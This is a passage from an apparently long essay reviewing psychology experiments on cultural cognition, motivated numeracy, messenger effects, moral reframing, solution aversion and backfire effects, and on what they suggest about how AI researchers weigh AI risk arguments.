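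If the average effect found with health messages did carry over, it would be modest. If AI researchers rated an AI risk argument on a nine-point scale and their ratings had a standard deviation of two points, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations would raise the average by about a third of a point. An experimenter would need about 1,100 participants to have a good chance of detecting it. The effect on defensive researchers could be larger. If only 30% of the sample were defensive and affirmation changed nobody else's rating, their ratings would have to rise by more than a full point to produce the same average increase.

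## Cultural cognition experiments on whether skilled reasoners are more biased

Dan Kahan and his colleagues hold that skilled reasoners are better at finding support for whatever their group already believes, so on a disputed subject, more skill should make opposing groups disagree more. If they are right, machine learning researchers' skill at reasoning about data doesn't ensure that they judge AI risk arguments fairly, whether they accept or reject the arguments. Kahan's best-known experiment supported the prediction, but most independent attempts to reproduce the result have failed.

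### Two value scales and the incentive to agree

Cultural cognition is the tendency to match one's beliefs about disputed risks to the values of one's group. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people learn from their preferred way of life which dangers to notice and worry about. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan presents his work as one of several competing ways to test their claims.

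Kahan measures values with two questionnaires, which *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) also uses. The 13-item hierarchy–egalitarianism scale covers attitudes to ranked institutions such as armies, churches and large companies. Agreeing that criminals and welfare cheats get all the breaks, for example, counts as hierarchical. The 17-item individualism–communitarianism scale covers how much people owe to one another. Agreeing that successful business people may enjoy their wealth as they please counts as individualist. The scales are separate, so someone can favour both a steep hierarchy and strong duties to the community.

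Most disputes about environmental and technological risks set hierarchical individualists against egalitarian communitarians. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, because believing it is would justify restricting it. Egalitarian communitarians already distrust industry and more readily believe warnings about it.

An ordinary citizen has little to gain from being right about such questions. Her opinion on global warming does not affect the climate, because one person's vote and purchases are too small to matter. But if everyone around her holds the opposite opinion, she could lose their trust, her reputation and even work. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) concludes that it is rational for her to believe what her group believes, although a society where everyone does this will be slow to recognise dangers.

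Kahan's theory describes a social version of identity threat, in which people protect their standing with others rather than, as in Steele's theory, their sense of their own worth. Kahan and colleagues also say that the conditions for it are rare. Americans do not divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether radiation from mobile phones is harmful. The pressure to protect one's standing arises only once a factual belief has become a sign of membership in one of two competing groups.

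### Who counts as an expert, and who worries about the climate

The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* reports that Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman surveyed 1,500 American adults for a study published in 2011. Participants saw a photograph of a fictional scientist and read about his career. He had earned degrees and held a post at leading universities, and he belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. Participants then read an extract from his book and said whether they considered him an expert. In some versions of the extract he described a risk as serious, and in others as slight or unproven.

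When the scientist called global warming an established danger, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were more than 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to consider him one. Scientists who wrote about nuclear waste or concealed handguns divided the groups similarly.

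Some of this is reasonable, because a person who gets the facts wrong is less likely to be an expert. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that global warming is dangerous, and assumes that experts answer such questions correctly 80% of the time and impostors 50% of the time. If she starts out 50% sure that a stranger is an expert, then by Bayes' rule she should be 60% sure if he agrees with her and 34% sure if he disagrees. If his credentials make her 95% sure at the start, those figures become 97% and 91%. Prior beliefs about the climate can therefore explain a large gap in perceived expertise for a stranger but only a small one for a member of the National Academy, unless the reader also distrusts the academy.

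Hinton and LeCun are like the academy member, since nobody doubts that they understand neural networks. A researcher who dismisses either of them on AI risk needs a reason other than lack of expertise, such as that understanding neural networks doesn't help much in predicting what advanced AI will do. That reason would be fair if the researcher applied it to both men.

*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012) measured skill, which the 2011 study did not. The researchers tested about 1,500 American adults on basic science and on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change poses. The people with the highest scores were the most divided, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the dispute. They were also not the most worried. Higher scores went with less concern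 among hierarchical individualists, but not among egalitarian communitarians.

A survey cannot show that skill caused the division. People who know more science probably also follow more political news, so they may know better what their own side thinks. Climate change may also be unusual. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on most of the supposedly partisan scientific issues they examined. Better reasoners were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs.

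### The skin cream and the handgun ban

In 2013 Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and a problem designed to be solved without any knowledge of its subject. The problem gave the results of an invented experiment. Some participants read about patients with a skin rash, some of whom had used a new cream for two weeks. They saw the four counts in this table, but not the percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

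| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 83.6% |

The correct answer is that the cream made rashes worse, because users were about nine percentage points less likely to recover than non-users. Most people take one of two shortcuts that suggest the cream works. Some compare 223 with 75 and see that three times as many users got better as got worse, but overlook that the ratio among non-users was five to one. Others compare 223 with 107 and see that more users than non-users got better, but overlook that there were fewer than half as many non-users.

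Other participants saw the same counts with the column headings swapped, so the cream helped but the shortcuts suggested that it did harm. Both versions of the problem are hard. Across the whole experiment, 59% of participants answered wrongly. Only 48% of the more numerate half solved the skin cream problem, compared with about 75% of those who answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly.

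The remaining participants saw the counts as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In the version that *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reproduces, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without one and fell in 21. The proportions suggest that gun control decreases crime, because crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of those without. A short cut gives the opposite answer. As before, swapping the headings reversed the correct answer.

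Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin cream data, but it made a large difference to how they read the gun data. The next table shows how much more likely highly numerate partisans were to find the correct answer about guns than less numerate partisans on the same side. The figures come from a statistical model comparing people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three correctly. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

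| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points (±16) | 3 points (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points (±20) | 11 points (±20) |

Numeracy seemed to help mainly when the correct answer was welcome. As a result, the accuracy gap between partisans who would welcome the correct answer and those who would not was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the highly numerate.

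Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that everyone starts with a shortcut. If numerate people like the answer it gives, they stop there and get the problem wrong like everyone else. If they don't like the answer, they look harder and discover that the shortcut misled them. Less numerate people may also look harder, but they are less likely to find the mistake.

On this account, the skilled partisans found a real error when they examined unwelcome data, and went wrong only where they saw no reason to look. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy? (2024)* argues that Kahan's mechanism therefore involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning, so the experiment gives little support to his theory. That may be too generous to the partisans, since someone who checks only unwelcome results will end up with a biased collection of beliefs even if every check is sound. An AI researcher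 who examines AI risk arguments closely but accepts optimistic forecasts unexamined could have the same problem.

The evidence that skill widens the gap was weak from the start. The increase from 25 to 45 points has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4 points. A sample of 1,111 has only about 110 people in its most numerate tenth, divided among four versions of the problem. Real experts might also dispute the official answer, because the nine-point difference between the two groups of cities is barely statistically significant given the number of cities (p is about 0.05), and cities that ban handguns probably differ from other cities in many ways. A statistician could reasonably refuse to conclude anything about gun bans from the table.

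### Attempts to reproduce the result

The experiment found that partisans read the data in their own side's favour, and that highly numerate partisans did so more. People often confuse these two findings. The claim that intelligence makes bias worse depends on the second finding, which other researchers have had much more trouble reproducing than the first.

Connor and colleagues gave the problem to 746 people, mostly British, with a strict immigration policy in place of the gun ban. Participants' values again affected their answers, but more numerate participants were no more divided than less numerate ones. Connor and colleagues describe this as reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, while others count it as a failed replication. The study had far fewer participants than the 1,600 planned, and everyone spent ten minutes researching medicine or immigration policy beforehand, so it could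 easily have missed a modest effect.

*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* reports a similar result from problems of varying difficulty. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the size of this advantage did not depend on their numeracy or the problem's difficulty. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate participants were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, but it was unclear whether they also favoured their own side more.

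Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, meaning they committed to a plan of analysis before seeing the data. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the replication's results as mixed, but other researchers describe it as a large study that failed to reproduce the finding. Stagnaro and colleagues list only one success by an independent team, in a study of Australians and climate change, along with six failures and three mixed results.

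Their count leaves out two studies by other American teams that Connor and colleagues consider successful. It also gives all failures equal weight, although the earliest, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had only 55 participants, almost all of them liberal. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website questioned whether a study like that was a convincing replication. Kahan and his original coauthor Ellen Peters also repeated their experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again.

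Kahan's main reply to the failures was that small samples of easily recruited volunteers do not represent ordinary Americans, especially those at the extremes of numeracy and partisanship. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was suitable. Each participant read about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, and the table used the same counts as the original study.

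Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics (confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). Numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the less numerate half appeared more biased. They were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half, but this difference was not statistically significant.

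This is the strongest test so far, and it undermines the claim that skilled people are more biased. Across all five topics, numerate partisans were more accurate than other partisans, but their accuracy depended about as much on whether the correct answer suited their politics, so the test does not show that skill removes bias.

### How prior beliefs could produce the same pattern

Even if more numerate partisans were further apart than less numerate ones, prior beliefs could explain the gap, as they could in the death penalty experiment. Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether gun bans reduce crime, and anyone may check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

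In an invented example, nobody cares whether gun bans work. Eighty per cent of liberals and 20% of conservatives expect a ban to reduce crime, and the rest expect it to increase crime. Everyone sees a table that seems at first glance to show that a ban increases crime but, read correctly, shows that it reduces crime. People accept their first impression unless it contradicts what they expected, in which case they check the table again. When they check, the highly numerate find the correct answer 80% of the time and the less numerate 40%.

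| | Liberals correct | Conservatives correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly numerate | 64% | 16% | 48 points |
| Less numerate | 32% | 8% | 24 points |

The gaps are close to the 45 and 25 points in the original experiment, even though nobody in the example is protecting an identity. Other percentages would change the gaps, but the highly numerate would still be further apart as long as they were better at finding the mistake.

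One of Kahan's own results suggests that expectations mattered. A person with average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban increasing crime than when they showed it reducing crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They suggest that many participants across the political spectrum expected the ban to be ineffective.

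James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied the same argument to climate opinion in a 2019 review. People who sincerely want the right answer may discount evidence because they distrust its source.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to separate the effects of prior beliefs and political identity in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). In three studies, they measured participants' politics and their prior beliefs about the facts. When they controlled for prior beliefs, political identity still affected how participants read the evidence, but the effect was no stronger among skilled reasoners. Skill did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior beliefs, as in the invented example.

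When Stagnaro and colleagues made the same adjustment, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and a match with prior beliefs separately added about 6 points. Unlike the 2021 studies, theirs found no sign that numeracy strengthened the effect of prior beliefs. In both sets of results, identity has some effect of its own and skill does not increase it.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, compared people's reasoning with Bayes' rule. Participants estimated the probability that a politically charged claim was true, received a clue of known reliability, and estimated again. Bayes' rule gives the correct second estimate for each person, whatever the first one was. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct estimate, and there was little evidence that they deviated more in their own side's favour. This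 method suits AI risk well because people can start from very different opinions without being counted as biased for it.

Kahan had answered part of this criticism in advance. In a 2015 essay for the Cultural Cognition Project, he argued that people's political outlook shapes both their existing beliefs and the weight they give to new evidence, so their beliefs seem to cause the bias when political outlook causes both. If he is right, controlling for prior beliefs removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. But a questionnaire also misses many relevant beliefs, such as how much a person trusts criminologists, and the analysis may attribute the effect of those beliefs to identity. The remaining 8 points could therefore understate or overstate the effect of identity.

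A new topic reduces this problem, so in 2009 Kahan's group chose nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, which most Americans then knew little about. People who received no information did not divide by cultural values. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, individualists and people with hierarchical values became more favourable towards it than egalitarians and communitarians did.

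This is better evidence of a cultural influence than the gun experiment, because participants could hardly have had settled opinions about nanotechnology to defend. They could still have drawn on general beliefs, such as whether companies usually hide the dangers of new products. Someone who has seen several industries hide dangers has reason to worry about the next one, even without any group loyalty.

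### From partisans to AI researchers

Kahan's theory requires a belief that marks membership of a group, and beliefs about AI risk may not have become such markers. The value scales also give no clear prediction. Hierarchical individualists might reject the risk argument because it invites regulation of a profitable industry. But some egalitarians reject it too, because they think talk of extinction flatters AI companies and distracts from harm to workers and minorities. People with opposite values can therefore reach the same conclusion, and a study that grouped both kinds of sceptic together could miss any effect of values.

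Values do seem to affect opinions about AI more generally. In 2022, Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reported a survey of several thousand American adults and about 400 technology workers studying for a master's degree in computer science. Individualism, egalitarianism and a general suspicion of technology helped predict attitudes to the use and regulation of AI in six applications. But these were practical applications, and a person's opinion about them is weak evidence of whether she expects advanced AI to escape human control.

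The groups that matter to AI researchers may be professional instead. A doctoral student might adopt the opinions of her supervisor's lab, and an engineer those of his employer. Testing this would require defining the groups by something other than opinions about AI risk. If "the safety community" means people who worry about AI risk, its members' worry isn't evidence of conformity. Better evidence would come from researchers who joined a lab for unrelated reasons, such as location, and then moved towards their colleagues' opinions.

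The incentives also differ. Kahan's citizen is not harmed by being wrong about the climate, because her opinion has no effect on it. A senior researcher's opinion about AI risk can affect what a company builds, so a mistake could matter a great deal, even to him. A junior researcher is closer to the citizen's position. She has little influence over AI, but disagreeing with the people who will write her references could hurt her career. If conformity explains opinions about AI risk, it should be strongest among people who depend on the goodwill of others and have little influence.

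AI researchers also lie outside the range of ability that these experiments measured well. One of the easier questions in the numeracy test asks people to express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Nearly all machine learning researchers would get top marks, so the test could not distinguish the most skilled of them from the rest. Applying the original experiment's result to them means extrapolating a trend among ordinary Americans to a group that the sample hardly contained, and the best replication did not find that trend.

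Numeracy differs from knowledge of the subject, and none of these experiments tested whether a criminologist reads data on gun bans less fairly than other people do. Expertise could make people better at defending a position, but it also gives them well-founded expectations and familiarity with the usual errors. Kahan's group found that judges put politics aside on legal problems but not on other questions. AI researchers have professional habits for evaluating experiments on language models, but not for estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so they may be partisan about that risk even if they judge the experiments impartially.

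The skin cream problem could be adapted to test this. AI researchers would say what result they expected from an experiment, then receive invented results with a subtle flaw, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data. Half would see results about whether a model deceives its users, and half about whether it translates accurately. Half of each group would see the opposite conclusion from the other half. Sceptics who found the flaw more often when the model appeared deceptive, even after their expectations were accounted for, would be showing selective scrutiny. So would worried researchers who found it more often when the model appeared honest.

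## Experiments comparing confrontational and identity-affirming messages

People who recommend presenting AI risk arguments more gently often mean several changes at once. A campaigner might stop blaming AI researchers for the danger, let a respected researcher make the case, appeal to values that engineers hold, or propose something other than halting AI development. Any of these could win more agreement, but sometimes for reasons unrelated to identity threat. Psychologists have studied these changes mostly on other disputed subjects, such as climate change and vaccines. The participants were all students, volunteers recruited online or members of the general public, rather than specialists judging claims in their own field.

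### Research that reflects badly on its audience

Video game players have some reason to feel accused by research concluding that violent games make people aggressive. Nauroth, Gollwitzer and Bender (2013) found that people who identified strongly as gamers rated such research lower than other players did. The difference was not simply due to the research conflicting with their opinions or gaming habits. Strongly identified gamers also thought less of both the study they had read and the field as a whole.

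Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, examined whether players would also attack the research in public. They asked 655 German university students who played video games to help choose studies for a new science blog. Each student read one study that found violent games increase aggression and another that found they don't. One study measured behaviour and the other used brain scans, and the researchers paired each method equally often with each conclusion. Students could then write comments for and against each study.

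The more strongly students identified as gamers, the worse they rated the study that found harm (a correlation of 0.29). Identification was almost unrelated to their ratings of the other study (−0.04). Strong identifiers also criticized the methods more, for example by saying the sample was too small, but only when the study found harm. A defensive AI researcher would presumably also raise technical objections that depend on the conclusion. But the correlation between identification and methodological criticism was weak, at 0.16.

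Someone who plays a lot of games and has seen no one turn violent would also find one of the two studies more believable than the other. The gamers' suspicion may have been partly right. Sørensen, Elson and Rothmund, one of whom worked on the blog experiments, discuss a reanalysis that gives reason to doubt the main summary of the evidence against violent games.

Another experiment avoided the problem of believability by giving all 459 participants the same study, which found harm. Participants took an easy word test and then read the study. The researchers then told a randomly chosen third that they had personally scored above average, and another third that gamers as a group score above average and other people below. The rest received no feedback.

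Among students who received no feedback, each extra point on the six-point scale of identification with gamers multiplied the odds of posting only criticism by 1.71. Among students who had heard gamers praised, the odds ratio was 0.82, which did not differ significantly from 1. Praise for a student's own score made critical comments less common overall but did not weaken their link with identification. People who feel that their group is threatened may therefore need reassurance about the group, which would matter if AI researchers take the risk argument as an attack on their profession more than on themselves.

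Praising gamers made the most committed ones less inclined to attack the research in public, but neither kind of praise noticeably changed how students rated the study or whether they clicked "like" or "dislike". A speaker who begins a talk at an AI company with compliments might likewise face fewer hostile questions and wrongly conclude that the audience agrees.

None of these experiments compared an accusing version of a text with a neutral version making the same claims, so there is little direct evidence about whether removing an accusation makes an argument more persuasive. Nauroth and colleagues cite the closest test, a 2014 experiment by Ashley Anderson and others on rude comments about nanotechnology. The rude comments led people who opposed the technology to see more risk in it and people who supported it to see less. Rudeness can apparently polarize readers, but in that experiment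 it came from commenters, not the author of the message.

### Who makes the argument

In the mid-2000s, Americans disagreed over whether to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Supporters pointed to the cancers the vaccine would prevent, while opponents feared side effects and thought vaccinated girls might take more sexual risks. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2008; final journal version 2010), Kahan, Braman and colleagues used this dispute to test how much the messenger matters.

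Their 1,538 participants were American adults. One group of 254 gave their opinions without reading any arguments, and 252 read one paragraph for the vaccination programme and one against it. The other 1,032 saw the same paragraphs beneath photographs of two fictional professors, along with the titles of their books. One professor had written about the evils of sexism, racism and homophobia, for example, and another about the "war on American manhood". The researchers randomly varied which professor made which argument.

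The table shows how risky people thought the vaccine was relative to its benefits, on a scale from 1 to 4. The figures are a statistical model's estimates for the two groups that disagree most about environmental risks.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no advocates | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
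| Arguments from the expected advocates | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Arguments from the opposite advocates | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Advocates equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The groups were 0.83 points apart when the advocates took the sides their books suggested, but only 0.16 apart when they took the opposite sides, the same gap as among people who had read nothing. The average of the two groups barely changed, because hierarchical individualists became less worried about the vaccine and egalitarian communitarians became more worried by about the same amount. Some of this symmetry comes from the model, in which sharing an advocate's values has the same effect on everyone. Still, if surprising messengers can win over sceptics, surprising messengers on the other side will probably work too. A prominent safety researcher who said the danger was exaggerated might reassure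 worried colleagues as much as Hinton's warnings alarm sceptical ones.

Readers influenced by the messenger could be reasoning sensibly rather than showing tribal loyalty. An advocate who argues against his own side's usual position may lose friends over it, so he has probably seen strong evidence, which is a reason to give his argument extra weight.

Kahan and colleagues advised against staging such surprises, because people who notice the manipulation may decide that the argument must be weak. Their example was Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. His support could have reassured other conservatives, but people soon learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign, and the state legislature overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues preferred to find people with varied values who sincerely held each position.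 In their experiment, advocates equally close to the reader's values reduced the gap only from 0.83 to 0.50.

### Appeals to the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of its opponents' values. Research on moral values suggests that American liberals are especially concerned with harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) argued that environmental campaigners were speaking mainly to liberals. In a sample of 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, appeals to harm were more common than appeals to any of the other values.

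Feinberg and Willer then recruited 308 people through Craigslist. Some read about the damage people do to the environment and the need to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. Others read about contamination and the need to purify the environment, with pictures of smog, a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking dirty water. A third group read a history of neckties.

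Conservatives who read the purity message scored an average of 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the harm message, and 0.39 points higher than those who read the text about neckties. They also expressed more belief in global warming. Liberals' environmental attitudes did not differ significantly between the three texts. After the purity message, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their environmental attitudes, although they still differed in their belief in global warming.

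The "conservatives" in this comparison were closer to moderates. The sample averaged 3.06 on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The comparison used estimates for people one standard deviation more conservative than that, at about 4.4, just above the scale's midpoint of 4. The experiment therefore shows little about determined opponents of environmental policy. The two messages also described different problems, and a person might care more about dirty drinking water than about a dying reef without being especially concerned about purity.

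Later results are mixed. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, list several studies that found similar effects, including one in Turkey, but their preregistered experiment with 705 American adults found none. They wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, after checking with 96 other people that most readers recognised the intended value. None of the three messages did more than an ordinary environmental message to bring conservatives closer to liberals, either in their intentions to conserve or in their willingness to receive more information. They also mention two earlier studies in which a conservative messenger failed to persuade conservatives.

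A much larger study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, January 2026), compared the ten most-cited strategies for persuading people about climate change. It had 13,544 American participants, and the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The purity message was among the stronger ones, according to ScienceUpFirst's piece of the same title.

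The more important finding for moral reframing is that the effects varied little between Democrats and Republicans. If purity messages work by matching conservative values, they should work mainly on conservatives. They may instead be persuasive whatever the reader's values. Robb Willer, who proposed the purity message with Feinberg, also worked on the megastudy, so hostility to the idea among the researchers cannot explain the result.

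*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that the message that did most to convince people the world had warmed was that scientists agree about human-caused climate change. This message gave people a reason to believe the claim instead of appealing to their identity. Campaigners cannot use the same approach for AI risk because the experts disagree.

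Climate Advocacy Lab, a campaign group, gives a similarly modest estimate from reviews of earlier experiments. On average, about one in 43 people who saw a climate message changed their mind. The group still thinks identity may matter for conservatives, and suggests conservative messengers and free-market policies.

Some recent results do favour tailoring messages. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 approaches in a second megastudy, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*. A message about the purity and sanctity of the land led Republicans to take financial actions such as donating, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Voelkel and colleagues found no increase in donations from any of their messages. With 17 approaches,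 several outcomes and two parties, a few successes could occur by chance, so the donation result needs repeating.

Tailored messages may also work best on people who least need persuading. In an experiment with parents in Argentina, *Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes* reports that a purity message raised trust in vaccines by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, mainly among parents whose children were already vaccinated. The study detected no effect among parents of undervaccinated children, but its sample included few of them. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2025 experiment by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

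AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of purity. A campaigner might guess that they value rigour or take pride in building systems that work, and so describe loss of control as an engineering failure. This may explain the argument well, but the climate experiments give little reason to expect it to persuade sceptical engineers much more than anyone else.

### Disliking the remedy

Some people may reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay tested this in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In the best-known experiment, Republicans considered a scientific forecast of global warming and a policy to address it. According to IFLScience, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy involved taxes or government regulation, and 55% did when it relied on new technology and the free market. Troy Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately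 threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014).

The fourth study found a similar effect among liberals. Supporters of gun control were more sceptical about the problem of crime when the proposed solution conflicted with their views on guns. This makes it harder to attribute the climate result to something unique to conservatives.

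The difference of 33 percentage points is far larger than any effect in the climate megastudy, but the experiments were small, with fewer than 200 participants each. If 30 Republicans had read each version, for example, the margin of error would be about 23 points either way, so the true difference could be as small as 10 points. An experiment like this also can't easily distinguish people who doubt a forecast because they dislike the policy attached to it from people who doubt it because they distrust its source. A Republican who thinks that environmentalists exaggerate warming to justify regulation has reason to trust a forecast less when it comes with a demand for regulation, even if he is wrong about environmentalists.

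Braman, Kahan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England (*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, 2012; final version 2015). Participants first read an article about geoengineering (using technology to counteract warming directly), limiting carbon emissions, or an unrelated subject. They then all judged the same study about climate change. Groups with opposing cultural values disagreed less about the study's validity if they had first read about geoengineering.

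Kahan's explanation is that people take in both the factual content of a scientific message and what it implies about their group. To people who admire industry and invention, emission limits imply that industry is to blame, whereas geoengineering offers industry a way to help. The article gave no obvious reason to think the climate study's methods were better, so this result is stronger evidence than Campbell and Kay's that an unwelcome remedy can affect how people judge evidence. But the gap between sceptics and believers can close because sceptics think better of the study, because believers think worse of it, or both, and only the first change would help someone persuade sceptics.

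Braman and colleagues tested whether reading about a comforting remedy makes people complacent about climate change. Those who had read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned than the control group.

Solution aversion may be the most relevant of these findings for AI researchers, because the remedy many campaigners propose is to slow or stop the researchers' work. An easy test would be to have half of a group of researchers read an argument about loss of control followed by a call for a moratorium, and the other half read the same argument followed by a call for more research on control. If the first half considered loss of control less likely, the remedy would be affecting their judgement of the risk. Even then, the researchers might be protecting their jobs or political principles rather than their view of themselves as good and competent people.

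### Whether confrontation hardens opponents

Advocates of gentle messages often warn that confronting people strengthens the beliefs being challenged, which psychologists call a backfire effect. The effect became well known largely through experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Undergraduates read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, and some also read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

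Researchers have since struggled to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They chose divisive issues on which backfire seemed likely, but found no correction that reliably produced it. Participants generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unfavourable to their own side. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire effects are rare and cannot explain why false political beliefs last so long.

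Corrections usually concern single facts, while accepting an AI risk argument means accepting much more. But people seem to respond to policy arguments in a similar way to corrections. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large experiments on divisive policy questions, including gun control, and found no sign that opposing evidence or arguments strengthened people's original views. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock draws on many such experiments to argue that people on opposite sides of an issue usually respond to information by moving in the same direction, by small and similar amounts. The climate megastudy's results for Democrats and Republicans fit this pattern.

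The HPV experiment partly fits this pattern. In both cultural groups, people who read the unattributed arguments thought the vaccine riskier than people who had read nothing, by an estimated 0.71 points among hierarchical individualists and 0.30 among egalitarian communitarians. Kahan and colleagues correctly emphasise that the groups moved further apart, but both moved in the same direction, so the increase in disagreement does not mean that anybody's opinion backfired.

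People who find an argument equally persuasive can also report different changes in probability. If two AI researchers give an argument the same weight and it moves one from 50% to 60%, it would move another who started at 5% to only about 7%.

Coppock also argues that people can dislike a message and still be persuaded by it. If so, a hostile reaction doesn't reliably show what someone believes afterwards. The gamers who posted angry comments might have become slightly more worried about violent games, and an AI researcher who complains about an alarming talk might still raise their estimate of the risk.

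These findings do not prove that confrontation is harmless. Wood and Porter's corrections contradicted people's beliefs without insulting them, and most experiments on policy arguments also give reasons without accusing anyone. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that rudeness may have effects that contrary facts do not. Experiments also pay people to read a message to the end, but an AI researcher who feels insulted can close the page, avoid the author's next paper and decline to work with people who share the author's views. Campaigners who use confrontation could therefore lose much of their audience even if they never make a listener more sceptical.

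The evidence indicates that people rarely become more opposed to an argument merely because it contradicts them, so the claim that confrontation hardens opponents is too strong as a general rule. Few studies have tested how much a personal accusation reduces persuasion, and experiments on voters and students cannot settle the question for machine learning researchers.

### What a softer message can leave out

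A message can get more agreement simply because it claims less. Consider a researcher who thinks there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will need better methods of control than exist today, and a 5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. He will agree with an article that makes the first claim and disagree with one that makes the second, without changing his mind about either. An experimenter who compared his reactions might conclude that the first article had made him less defensive.

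To test whether softer wording persuades, an experimenter would have to ask both groups about the same strong claim afterwards. If readers of the softer article still gave catastrophe a 5% chance, they would have approved of the article without changing their estimate. It would also help to ask whether they would make a personal sacrifice, such as giving up a project, or support a particular regulation. In the climate megastudy, several messages shifted attitudes but none raised donations, so even real changes of opinion may not lead to action.

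Changing the proposed remedy has a similar drawback. The free-market version of Campbell and Kay's experiment persuaded more Republicans that the world would warm, but a campaigner who believes that only regulation will work would have to give up that solution to gain their agreement. In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, Skuce (2015) argued that the article participants read in the geoengineering experiment bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, and that the experiment had not achieved what its abstract claimed. If an accurate article would have been less reassuring, it might not have reduced disagreement as much.

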